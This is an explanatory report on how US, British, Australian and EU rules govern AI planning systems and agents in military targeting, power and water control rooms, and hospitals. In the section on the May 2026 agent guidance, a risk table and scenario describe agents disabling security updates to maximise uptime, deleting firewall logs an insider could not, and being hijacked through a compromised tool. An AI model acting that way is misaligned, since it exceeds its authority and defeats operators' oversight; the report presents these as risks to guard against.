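Officials currently have a reason to avoid calling a system a weapon. A memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 gives lawyers ten days to review a counter-drone weapon once they have the necessary information, but exempts systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, from extensive review. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, anyone who rejects a request must also sign an explanation. The memorandum covers only counter-drone equipment, where delay can also kill people.

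### Human judgment and the senior review

The directive's central requirement is that weapons be designed to let their users exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for carrying the phrase over from 2012 without resolving its ambiguity. A flexible standard has advantages, since a crew under missile attack has seconds to decide while a staff planning next week's strikes has days, and one fixed rule would suit neither. But the word "appropriate" leaves the department to judge its own compliance, and an outsider would struggle to show that a given level was inappropriate.

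The senior review makes the phrase more concrete. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the research official. Reviewers check, among other things, that:

- the system finishes its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise stops or asks for input;
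- the design and the planned use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets;
- operators can understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions off;
- testing under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, supports the claims made for the system;
- engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

Approval lapses if the algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the system falls outside what the reviewers approved. Any reviewing official can ask the deputy secretary to waive the review for urgent military need.

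None of this is compulsory for a planner that the directive doesn't cover, but the staff officer can use it as a checklist with little rewriting. A target list also needs an expiry time and a geographic boundary, and a planner that has passed either should ask for new instructions.

The directive is also limited to the Department of Defense. It does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, as the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic pointed out. In joint operations, an officer who passes a planner's list to another agency cannot assume that the agency follows the same procedure.

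### The June 2026 memorandum and the missing update

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September, and required a review every year afterwards. No updated directive had become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without publishing it. A staff officer should work from the January 2023 version and ask the department's policy office, which oversees the directive, whether anything has replaced it.

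The memorandum gives few clues about what an update would change. It calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllable here means that people can monitor a system's operation and results and correct it. A system that acts without waiting for approval, while a person watches and can intervene, would meet this definition, so the memorandum does not require a human in the loop. It also doesn't forbid such a requirement, so the Pentagon could keep the 2023 wording on human judgment.

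The memorandum also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden issued in October 2024, and its associated guidance. The Biden administration had published a framework alongside that earlier memorandum that prohibited some uses of AI and required extra safeguards for others. The national security agencies were instead to have a new policy on governing AI in "national security systems", also within 90 days. In US law, that term includes systems that command and control military forces. The staff officer's planner may well be one, so this less noticed policy could matter more to it than a new version of the weapons directive. The new memorandum also ordered a classified annex and standard testing methods, and some of this material may never be public.

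The memorandum's section on accountability concentrates on censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and the privacy of Americans. Commanders at every level remain accountable for obligations in these areas. The section has no comparable passage on foreign civilians put at risk by a bad target list. Their protection rests on the general requirement to follow applicable law. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, the civil-liberties group EPIC (2026) argued that the memorandum merely pays lip service to constitutional rights and privacy. The memorandum expressly creates no enforceable rights, as is usual for presidential memoranda, so no one can go to court to enforce it.

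Some senior officers want more than formal accountability. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Florida that he could foresee AI determining which targets to hit. According to AP, he added that people must first be confident that the AI will deliver violence only where they intend.

### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

Joint doctrine guides a staff officer's daily work more directly than presidential policy does. It sets out how US forces choose targets, and commanders follow it unless they judge that exceptional circumstances require otherwise. The Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the text and described it in June, in a report that NDTV carried.

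A new chapter on the future of targeting predicts a move from "'human in the loop' systems, in which a human initiates actions" to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", also known as human-on-the-loop systems. The chapter says US forces may need completely autonomous systems because of the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI.

But the same document warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix on automation's past difficulties stresses that it does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their areas, and for obeying the law of war, whichever tool they use. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't provide them. Its new material on reducing civilian harm appeared weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation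 of the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, although Bloomberg could not establish whether the revision reflected lessons from that war.

Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This is compatible with the text, because the chapter concerns the future and the official was describing the present. The official did not explain which decisions are critical.

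The chapter on the future is a forecast. It does not authorise a staff officer, or anyone else, to switch a planning system from proposing actions to taking them today. The passages on commanders' responsibility already apply. The public is worse placed than staff officers because the newest edition available to it dates from 2018.

### Policy that rewards speed

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026, subtitled *Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance*, puts speed first. It calls for an "AI-first" force and includes a contract clause on lawful use that became the centre of the dispute with Anthropic. The strategy does not change the law of armed conflict or the directive, but it may affect how people apply them, because an officer who delays a planner for another month of checks is now acting against the department's stated priority. In a speech that month, Hegseth argued that the risks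 of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". That risk might be reasonable for software that schedules maintenance, but with target lists some of the harm falls on civilians, who have no say in the decision.

MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that requires developers to treat AI-generated code as unverified input. A person must review and approve AI-made changes to security-critical or safety-critical functions, and teams must record which models and versions they used. If AI helped to write the staff officer's planner, those records should exist and are worth requesting. The instruction covers software development but not the plans that the finished software produces.

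The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command is another sign of the department's direction. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 as a headquarters under a four-star officer that would build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for all the services. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that a 30 November memo set 1 October 2027 as the target date for the command to begin operating. The Pentagon planned to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January.

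Its legal basis is not settled. Vincent writes that a new combatant command needs authority from Congress. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* argues that the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, but that the special budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. Under the memo, if Congress does nothing, the secretary would delegate whatever powers he already has.

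Section 917 of the Senate's defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027 would authorise a similar body, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, with its own budget line, career fields and authority over operational testing. The House passed its bill in July without a matching provision. As of mid-November, the Senate had not voted on its version, and staff from both chambers were negotiating a compromise, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If Congress does not pass a defence authorisation bill before 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the next Congress will have to start again under Democratic committee chairs.

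These plans would not directly regulate an AI planning system used at headquarters. They would, however, give testing authority to a command that exists to field autonomous systems quickly, so the same command would also judge whether those systems work. If planning systems later feed targets to its drones, the command could be testing both the planning systems and the drones.

### How far the Pentagon follows its own guidance

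A planner outside the weapons directive is still covered by the Pentagon's guidance on responsible AI. In 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means, in part, that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles apply to AI in general, so they cover the staff officer's planner. A 2021 memo added six tenets on matters such as oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explained to NPR that the tenets are weaker than they look because they come from a memo, which is "not a department instruction".

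Czyz directed the review behind GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February. The auditors surveyed officials from ten parts of the department about one project each, including projects on automatic target recognition and agentic AI. Most had taken at least initial steps to apply the department's responsible AI tenets. But KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a republished NPR story, says four of the ten officials reported that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Six officials had identified risks in using their project in an operational environment.

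These figures do not give a failure rate for the Pentagon, because GAO selected the ten projects and some were at an early stage. Even in a random sample of ten, four cases would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. A project rated "not aligned" may still be safe, since it can meet a sensible standard that nobody wrote into its requirements. The six who had identified risks may have looked harder than the rest. The answers on monitoring are more troubling, because an official who is building a system ought to know whether anyone will monitor it in use, and planning for that takes little effort at the start.

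The Pentagon division that promotes responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that they were unlikely to fill the others while their office was being restructured. The working council that shares advice between the military services did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. During that time, four parts of the department ran into problems that more collaboration might have eased. Of the 64 efforts in the department's implementation plan, 29 remained incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing shortage, but had carried out neither by 22 October.

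Three people cannot examine 378 projects in any depth, so the staff officer should not assume that someone else has checked the planner. It would be sensible to ask the programme office in writing which tenets its requirements reflect and who will monitor the planner after it enters service. If the office does not know, the headquarters can name its own monitor before the first exercise.

### Britain and Australia

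Britain's Joint Service Publication 936 (version 1.1, November 2024) directs how the Ministry of Defence develops and uses AI generally, so it covers an AI planner that fires nothing, whether or not the planner counts as a weapon system. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional study, the publication's standard is "appropriate human oversight", and the wider British framework aims at meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement".

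The British wording is weaker than the American in one respect, because a person can oversee a system just by watching it, whereas exercising judgment suggests making a decision. "Meaningful human control" is stronger, and campaigners against autonomous weapons prefer it, but "context-appropriate" restores most of the flexibility that Human Rights Watch criticised in the US directive. The difference in scope is more useful, since a British staff officer can start by asking what oversight the planning system needs, while an American officer must first work out whether the weapons directive applies.

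Australia appears to be further behind on policy, as the title of The Cove's article suggests it has yet to choose its own standard. Like Britain, though, it has ratified Additional Protocol I, so officers from both countries owe the duties in Article 57 under the treaty itself, and their governments must carry out Article 36 reviews. In a combined headquarters where all three countries use one planner, the British and Australian lawyers may ask for a legal review that US policy does not require. Whether to carry one out is easiest to settle before the planner's first list reaches a commander.

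## Finding the rules for power, water and transport

The staff officer's planner is subject to binding law that hardly mentions AI. By contrast, governments have published plenty of advice about AI agents for an engineer in a power company's control room, but it is voluntary, and the EU duties most likely to apply to such an agent start only in December 2027.

### Why a control room is different from an office

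Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and switches. Its errors can cause physical damage, which, unlike a wrong figure in an invoice, can't be fixed by correcting or restoring files. For example, if a controller shuts a valve on a large water main too quickly, the moving water produces a pressure surge that can burst the pipe.

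Timing is also much tighter. When a tree falls on a high-voltage line, protection equipment typically disconnects the line in about a tenth of a second. A language model can take several seconds to answer, so it may help plan next week's maintenance but is too slow to clear that fault. A late command can do more harm than no command, because the network may have changed since the agent last checked it.

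Utilities keep controllers for decades, and many older ones execute any correctly formed command without checking who sent it. An office administrator can usually remove an agent's permission on the machine it uses, but a water engineer may have to block the agent's commands elsewhere on the network because the controller has no permission settings.

Dangerous plant usually has a safety system separate from its ordinary controls. Suppose the controls on a boiler let the pressure rise too far once a year, and a separate shutdown device fails on one in a thousand such occasions. If the failures are independent, a dangerous overpressure should occur about once in a thousand years. If an agent has access to both systems, the failures may no longer be independent, because one mistaken sequence of commands could raise the pressure and also change the shutdown setting. At worst, a dangerous overpressure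 could then occur about once a year.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, representing seven countries in all, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). It gives owners of such equipment four principles covering machine learning, language models and AI agents.

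"Understand AI" is partly about staff. People who rely on an AI system can lose the skills they would need if it failed, so the agencies want operators to keep practising those skills and to check the system's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or voltage readings. They also warn about false alarms. Suppose a monitor examines 100,000 pump readings, 100 of them from pumps about to fail. If it catches 99 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, it raises 99 real alarms and 999 false ones. A supplier could truthfully call this monitor 99 per cent accurate, yet only about one alarm in eleven would be real, and operators would soon learn to ignore it.

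"Consider AI Use in the OT Domain" advises owners of operational technology (OT) to ask whether an established technology would do the job before they choose AI. The agencies give the example of a fictional system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. Its owner sets targets in advance, including a 25 per cent cut in downtime, and requires false alarms to be rare. Owners should also find out what AI suppliers have already built into their equipment, since a utility can acquire an AI system just by replacing a device.

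Under the principle on governance and assurance, owners should assign responsibilities, test on equipment that is not running a live service, and set thresholds for going back to a non-AI system. The last principle covers oversight and failsafes. Owners should list every AI component and whatever depends on it, log the AI's actions under its own identity, and write down how to bypass it.

People, not the software, remain responsible for safety. "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety," CISA and its partners write, meaning the part of safety that depends on equipment working correctly. They do not specify which humans, so the utility needs to decide before installation who is responsible. Otherwise, the supplier, the control engineer and the chief executive could each blame the others after an accident.

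The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology because they can produce plausible but false information. CISA places such models mainly on business networks, where they work on data exported from the plant. Smaller predictive models may run in the controllers, for example to detect anomalies. By this standard, a language model may draft a maintenance schedule but may not decide whether a line is safe to touch. It is less clear how the advice applies when an engineer approves the model's proposal but has no independent way to check it.

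The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, which still allows some automatic control. Where an AI system changes control logic, CISA recommends safety thresholds, readings from other sensors and points at which a person must intervene. The process should also be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation.

For AI systems that only analyse data, the preferred arrangement is for the plant to send data out without giving the system a standing connection back in. A mistaken or hijacked agent could then mislead an engineer but could not open a circuit breaker. This is probably the most useful advice in the document because compliance is easy to check, as with other limits on connections.

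### The agent guidance of May 2026

Six agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States published further advice on 1 May 2026, this time about agents built on language models, wherever they run. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is relevant to the staff officer too, since NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, encouraged defence organisations to adopt its measures. The agencies divide the risks into five classes:

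| Class of risk | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool and gains a purchasing agent's power to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The system checks permissions badly or only once | The agent keeps using an old authorisation after an attacker has taken over a component |
| Behaviour | The agent reaches its goal in an unintended way | An agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates because they require restarts |
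| Structure | Errors spread between connected agents and tools | One agent invents a fact and the next one acts on it |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out what caused an action | Several agents' logs each record only part of a wrong payment |

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own identity and only the access its task requires. The system should check authorisation at every request, issue short-lived credentials for high-impact actions, and prevent agents from changing their own privileges. They illustrate the risk of excess access with a scenario in which an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to do so, although the insider does not.

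Organisations should deploy agents in phases, starting with low-risk tasks and adding access and autonomy only as evaluations justify it. They should also be ready to take autonomy away after failures. The agencies do not specify how much good performance justifies the next phase, so each utility has to set that standard itself, preferably before the agent has had a run of successes.

People, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The Australian Signals Directorate advises classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring approval before any high-impact action. Reversibility needs to be judged carefully in a control room. An engineer can reopen a switch a second after closing it, but the current may already have injured or killed a worker touching the line.

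The guidance says in its introduction that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but it later recommends requiring both human approval and agreement among several agents for high-stakes actions. An organisation that strictly followed the introduction would have no such actions to approve. The agencies probably want a second safeguard in case an agent strays beyond its task, and they acknowledge that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Agreement among agents is a weak safeguard if they all use the same language model, because they may all make the same mistake.

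Neither document has legal force. CISA and its partners say that following their guidance is voluntary, and the Australian Signals Directorate describes its text as general material that readers should not treat as legal advice. But if a utility ignores these published warnings and then has an accident, a court or insurer may well ask why.

### Critical infrastructure in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act binds civil utilities, which cannot rely on its military exclusion. Point 2 of Annex III classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

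According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the European Commission's draft guidelines add the condition that the operator must be a "critical entity" designated by a member state under a separate directive on resilience. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one water company but not at its neighbour. The supplier may not know which company is designated, because operators don't have to disclose this, though they can require high-risk compliance in their purchasing documents.

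A safety component is one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, excludes from this definition systems used only for non-safety aspects of tasks, such as improving efficiency. Any system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts, so a supplier cannot avoid the duties by calling such a system an optimiser.

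The Commission's examples, as McCann FitzGerald summarises them, show roughly where the boundary lies:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts the traffic lights | Offers insights into traffic flow without directly triggering changes |
| Serves as a pressure sensor in a water-pressure monitoring system | Predicts maintenance on a gas pipeline whose safety systems work independently |
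| Detects anomalies in critical grid functions such as stability or shutdown | Forecasts electricity demand while other systems handle safety |

The anomaly detector is high-risk even though it operates nothing, so a system can be high-risk even when a person makes the final decision. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement does not affect the classification under the draft because it does not change the system's purpose. Human involvement is one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

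These guidelines deserve some caution. The Commission was still consulting on the draft in June 2026, before the Omnibus became law, and even the final guidelines will not be binding, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. The draft also focuses on systems that directly protect infrastructure, which is hard to reconcile with the Omnibus's broader wording about any system whose failure would endanger people.

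Article 14 sets out the human oversight that a high-risk system needs. The supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without sufficient checking;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
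- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The operator must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For infrastructure, Article 14 does not require anyone to approve each action. An agent that acts by itself while an engineer watches could comply if the engineer can intervene in time.

The European Union postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For the uses listed in Annex III, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, the date is 2 August 2028.

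Much of transport belongs to the product category. Traffic control is in Annex III, but trains and aircraft come under their own product laws. Only a few articles of the AI Act apply to them directly, and Article 14 isn't one of them. In aviation, for example, the EU must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes detailed safety rules. A railway or airline should therefore look for its oversight duties in transport law.

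### Grid and nuclear rules in the United States

The United States has no general law equivalent to Annex III, so the binding rules depend on the equipment. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards for the bulk power system, roughly the large power stations and high-voltage lines. These standards become mandatory once the federal energy regulator approves them. Companies that direct this system must have certified people on shift in their control rooms, restrict access to important computers, and authorise and document changes to those computers. These duties cover an AI agent on such a computer much as they cover other software, although NERC wrote them before anyone proposed putting language-model agents in control rooms. An agent can assist the person on shift but cannot replace them, because it cannot hold an operator's certificate.

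Rules are stricter for nuclear reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission allows only licensed operators to handle the controls that directly affect a reactor's power. Reactors also have automatic control and shutdown systems, but the commission has reviewed these as part of the reactor's design. A plant that wanted an agent to operate equipment would probably have to put it through the same review, and some changes to a plant need the commission's approval in advance.

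The commission's 2023 strategic plan for AI describes a scale from software that offers insights to software that makes decisions with no human involvement. It suggests that more autonomous systems may need closer scrutiny. The plan prepares the commission's staff for such applications but places no duties on plants.

### An agent that gains authority to switch

Suppose a European distribution company, which carries electricity from the high-voltage grid to homes, uses an agent to plan switching for repairs. A line from substation A has three sections. Switch P separates sections 1 and 2, and switch Q separates sections 2 and 3. Switch T, normally open, can connect the far end of section 3 to substation B.

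A crew has to repair section 2. The agent proposes opening P, opening Q and then closing T, which isolates section 2 and supplies the customers on section 3 from substation B. If T closes while Q is still closed, power from B flows into the section where the crew is about to work. Substation B also needs spare capacity. If it can carry 10 megawatts and already carries 7, it can take on section 3 at noon, when those customers use 2 megawatts, but not in the evening, when they use 4.

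At first the agent only writes its proposal on an engineer's screen. The engineer checks the order and the load, sends the commands, and lets the crew start once section 2 is confirmed dead and the switches are locked. After six months of good proposals, the company allows the agent to send the commands itself while an engineer watches. The plan may be exactly the same as the day before, but the rules are not:

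| Rule | While the agent proposes | Once the agent switches |
|---|---|---|
| CISA guidance (voluntary) | The proposal goes through the normal change procedure; data need only flow out of the plant | The company should limit control without a human in the loop, and add thresholds and a way back to manual switching |
| Australian Signals Directorate guidance (voluntary) | Read-only access is enough | Switching is a high-impact action that needs prior approval and short-lived credentials |
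| AI Act, Annex III point 2 | Arguable | Probably high-risk, if the company is a critical entity |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Applies only if the agent is already high-risk | Applies if the agent is high-risk, including the duty to provide a safe stop |

If the company were American, NERC's standards would make little difference at either stage, because federal law largely excludes local distribution from them. State regulators and workplace-safety law would be more relevant.

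The entry marked "arguable" depends on the company's other protections. If a separate interlock prevents T from closing while Q is closed, a bad proposal is much less dangerous, and the agent resembles the demand forecaster that the Commission treats as outside the high-risk class. Without an interlock, a tired engineer might carry out a fatal proposal, so the engineer's presence would not by itself settle the classification. The company should therefore get legal advice while the agent can only make proposals. Once the agent can close T itself, the company will find it much harder to argue that a failure would endanger no one.

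Having an engineer watch the agent may satisfy Article 14, but it is less than the prior approval that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend. A company that followed their advice would require the engineer's approval at least for closing T, the step that can electrocute the crew. The company also has to decide what a safe stop is. If the engineer halts the agent after P and Q have opened but before T closes, the crew is protected but section 3 has no power, which could endanger someone there who uses a ventilator at home.

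The company may also take on the supplier's legal role. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an organisation that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose becomes the system's "provider", with the design duties of that role. The European Union now requires the original supplier to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The supplier is exempt if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Suppliers have an obvious reason to specify this routinely, so the company should read its contract before it changes the agent's permissions.

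The duties also depend on when the agent gets switching authority. A high-risk system in service before 2 December 2027 is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company might therefore grant the authority in November 2027 to avoid the duties. If it waits until January 2028, the agent would probably not be exempt, even if the company argues that a new permission is not a new design, because the agent was not high-risk before the deadline and so had no exemption to keep.

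## Finding the rules for hospitals

In a hospital, the rules depend mainly on how directly a planning system affects a patient's treatment. One ward may use software that allocates beds, software that ranks drugs for a doctor and software that sets an insulin dose, and different rules apply to each.

| What the planner does | Example | Position under US device law |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the hospital | Fits patients to beds, theatres and staff | Usually outside |
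| Advises on one patient's treatment | Ranks drugs for a doctor to choose from | Inside, unless the doctor can check the basis of the advice |
| Acts on a patient | Adjusts an insulin pump | Inside |

### Advice that a clinician can check

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Software counts as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, and the maker may then have to give the agency evidence that it is safe and effective before selling it. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document without binding force, explains how the agency applies the exemption. The software must meet four conditions:

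- it does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace or continuous glucose readings;
- it works on medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and published guidelines;
- it makes recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgment;
- the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so need not rely primarily on the software.

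For the last condition, FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language which patients the software is for, what information it uses, and how they developed and tested the algorithm. The output should also show anything missing from the patient's record.

Two of the agency's examples show that whether a program counts as a device can depend on what it discloses to the doctor. One program ranks cancer drugs by searching a database of clinical studies. It is exempt because it shows the doctor the full studies and which of them best match the patient. Another ranks treatments for depression in much the same way, but it is a device because it does not provide the full studies or identify the closest matches.

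FDA also considers how urgent the decision is. It reasons that a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice, and that automation bias increases under time pressure. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts can avoid device enforcement, but not if the prediction is for the next 24 hours.

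A language model's explanation of a ranking does not prove how the model reached it. A developer who wants the exemption would therefore do better to have the model retrieve and display published studies, so that a doctor can check the recommendation against them. Even then, the exemption depends on what the developer intends the doctor to be able to do. Software does not become a medical device just because a doctor accepts every suggestion without reading it, although wrong AI advice has misled doctors in experiments.

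### What changed in January 2026

FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a slightly corrected version on 29 January. The main change concerns software that offers a single recommendation instead of a list. According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), the agency will now use "enforcement discretion" if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements against such software, for example a program that recommends one particular antibiotic. The software is still legally a device, and the agency could change this policy. At a briefing on the guidance, FDA staff stressed that the four conditions in the statute had not changed.

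Arnold & Porter's *FDA cuts red tape on clinical decision support software* (2026) notes that the agency does not define "clinically appropriate". The developer therefore makes the first judgment about whether only one option is suitable, and has a commercial reason to conclude that only one is. A doctor who is shown only one antibiotic also has to think of the alternatives unaided. But a rule that requires a list of options can push developers to add poor ones just to stay exempt.

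The agency also moved the test for urgent decisions from the third condition to the fourth, so a tool for urgent decisions now fails because nobody has time to check it. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), Gonzalez and Newberger point out that FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual for revisions of this size. The corrected version mentions AI only in a list of possible methods, so it gives developers of language-model agents little specific help.

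### How regulators approve a closed loop

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin, and too much can kill them within hours. An automated insulin delivery system connects a glucose sensor to a pump through a control program, which typically adjusts the dose every five minutes. The FDA approved the first such system for sale in 2016, so it has ten years' experience with software that treats patients without anyone approving each dose. Most users still have to enter their meals into the system.

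A simplified controller shows why a regulator can accept this. Let *G* be the predicted glucose level, *T* the target, *b* the patient's usual insulin rate, *k* a number that sets how strongly the controller reacts, and *u*ₘₐₓ the highest rate allowed. The pump's rate is

*u* = min(*u*ₘₐₓ, max(0, *b* + *k*(*G* − *T*))).

Suppose the usual rate is 1 unit an hour and the limit is 3. If the sensor sticks at a falsely high reading for an hour, the pump delivers at most 2 units too many. If each unit lowers this patient's glucose by 40 milligrams per decilitre, the extra 2 units lower it by at most 80, for example from 150 to 70, which is about where low blood sugar begins. A second hour of the same error could be fatal. The designer can therefore calculate how quickly the system must detect a bad sensor.

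Control-IQ, a controller from Tandem that FDA authorised in 2019, stops its automatic adjustments when it has had no sensor readings for a while, and the pump returns to a preset rate as a safe fallback. Alarms warn the user of low glucose or a blocked tube. For controllers of this type, FDA requires clinical data, a study showing that the intended users can operate the device safely, and evidence that treatment stays safe if the sensor and pump lose contact. The device must also record critical events. In the six-month trial of 168 people that supported Control-IQ, the share of time that users' glucose was in the target range rose from 61 to 71 per cent, while the comparison group stayed at 59 per cent.

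Many of these rules would also work for an agent built on a language model. Developers can put dose limits in a separate program that the model cannot alter, test whether patients understand the alarms, record every action, and run a trial.

Other parts are harder to transfer. An insulin controller outputs a number within a fixed range, whereas an agent that talks to patients can also harm them by what it says, for example by reassuring someone whose symptom needs an ambulance. Glucose readings show within hours whether an insulin dose was wrong, while a heart drug may damage the kidneys for weeks before a blood test reveals it. Device makers can ask the FDA to authorise planned software changes in advance, but this is difficult if another company controls the underlying model and updates it on its own schedule.

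The fallback also differs, because the insulin pump can return to a preset rate, while an agent that stops usually needs to pass the case to a clinician, and one has to be available. Referring a patient to a doctor may not be safe if the patient has just run out of heart medication on a Friday night.

### An agent for heart failure

The US government is paying for an attempt to get a language-model agent authorised as a medical device. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds high-risk medical research, runs the programme, called ADVOCATE. It launched on 13 January 2026, according to the American Hospital Association's *ARPA-H announces program develop and deploy AI tools cardiovascular disease management* (2026). ARPA-H wants an agent that reads patient records, writes and changes prescriptions, and recognises when a human should step in.

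The programme concentrates on heart failure partly for legal reasons. Its manager, the cardiologist Haider Warraich, explains in BenefitsPRO's *The Trump administration seeks to authorize generative AI in high-risk clinical care* (2026) that the FDA can authorise a technology only if it has an intended use. General-purpose agents have no obvious intended use, so a hospital should not assume that authorisation for heart failure would cover the same model's advice on kidney disease.

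Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc are building the agent. Updoc's design is closest to the insulin controller. A language model handles the conversation, but a rules system built by clinicians checks every proposed action against approved protocols before it is carried out. This protects patients from actions outside the protocols, though the rules system can still approve the wrong action if the model has misunderstood what the patient said.

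Stanford University is building a separate supervisor system to monitor the clinical agents after deployment. It first picks out unusual cases, then checks them against rules, and finally uses an auditing agent that gives reasons for its finding on each claim. According to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*, Warraich considers this the harder part of the project because healthcare lacks ongoing monitoring for AI systems that keep learning. In its announcement, ARPA-H describes real-time detection of unsafe recommendations but does not specify whether the supervisor can block a prescription before it reaches the pharmacy. The supervisor is also a weaker safeguard if it shares an underlying model with the agents it monitors.

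The programme has a budget of $62.7 million over four years. Developers must apply to the FDA within 24 months of their contracts, and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the results independently. Kaiser Permanente, one of the health systems taking part, plans to run the agents first in shadow mode, where their recommendations do not affect care, and then in randomised trials. No results yet show whether the agents are safe.

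### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah has moved faster by waiving its own rules. Under an agreement of 6 January 2026, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs for long-term conditions. It initially charged $4 per renewal. The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances, and the company excluded all injectable drugs. The AI asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and must pass complicated or contradictory cases to a doctor.

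The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out the state's plan for three phases. In phase one, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, a clinician reviews renewals soon after the AI issues them, and in phase three clinicians check a random sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a different phase two, in which the company samples only 10 per cent of cases. The two versions would give very different protection. If 30 renewals in a thousand were questionable, full review could find all of them, though only after patients had the drug, while a 10 per cent sample would contain about three.

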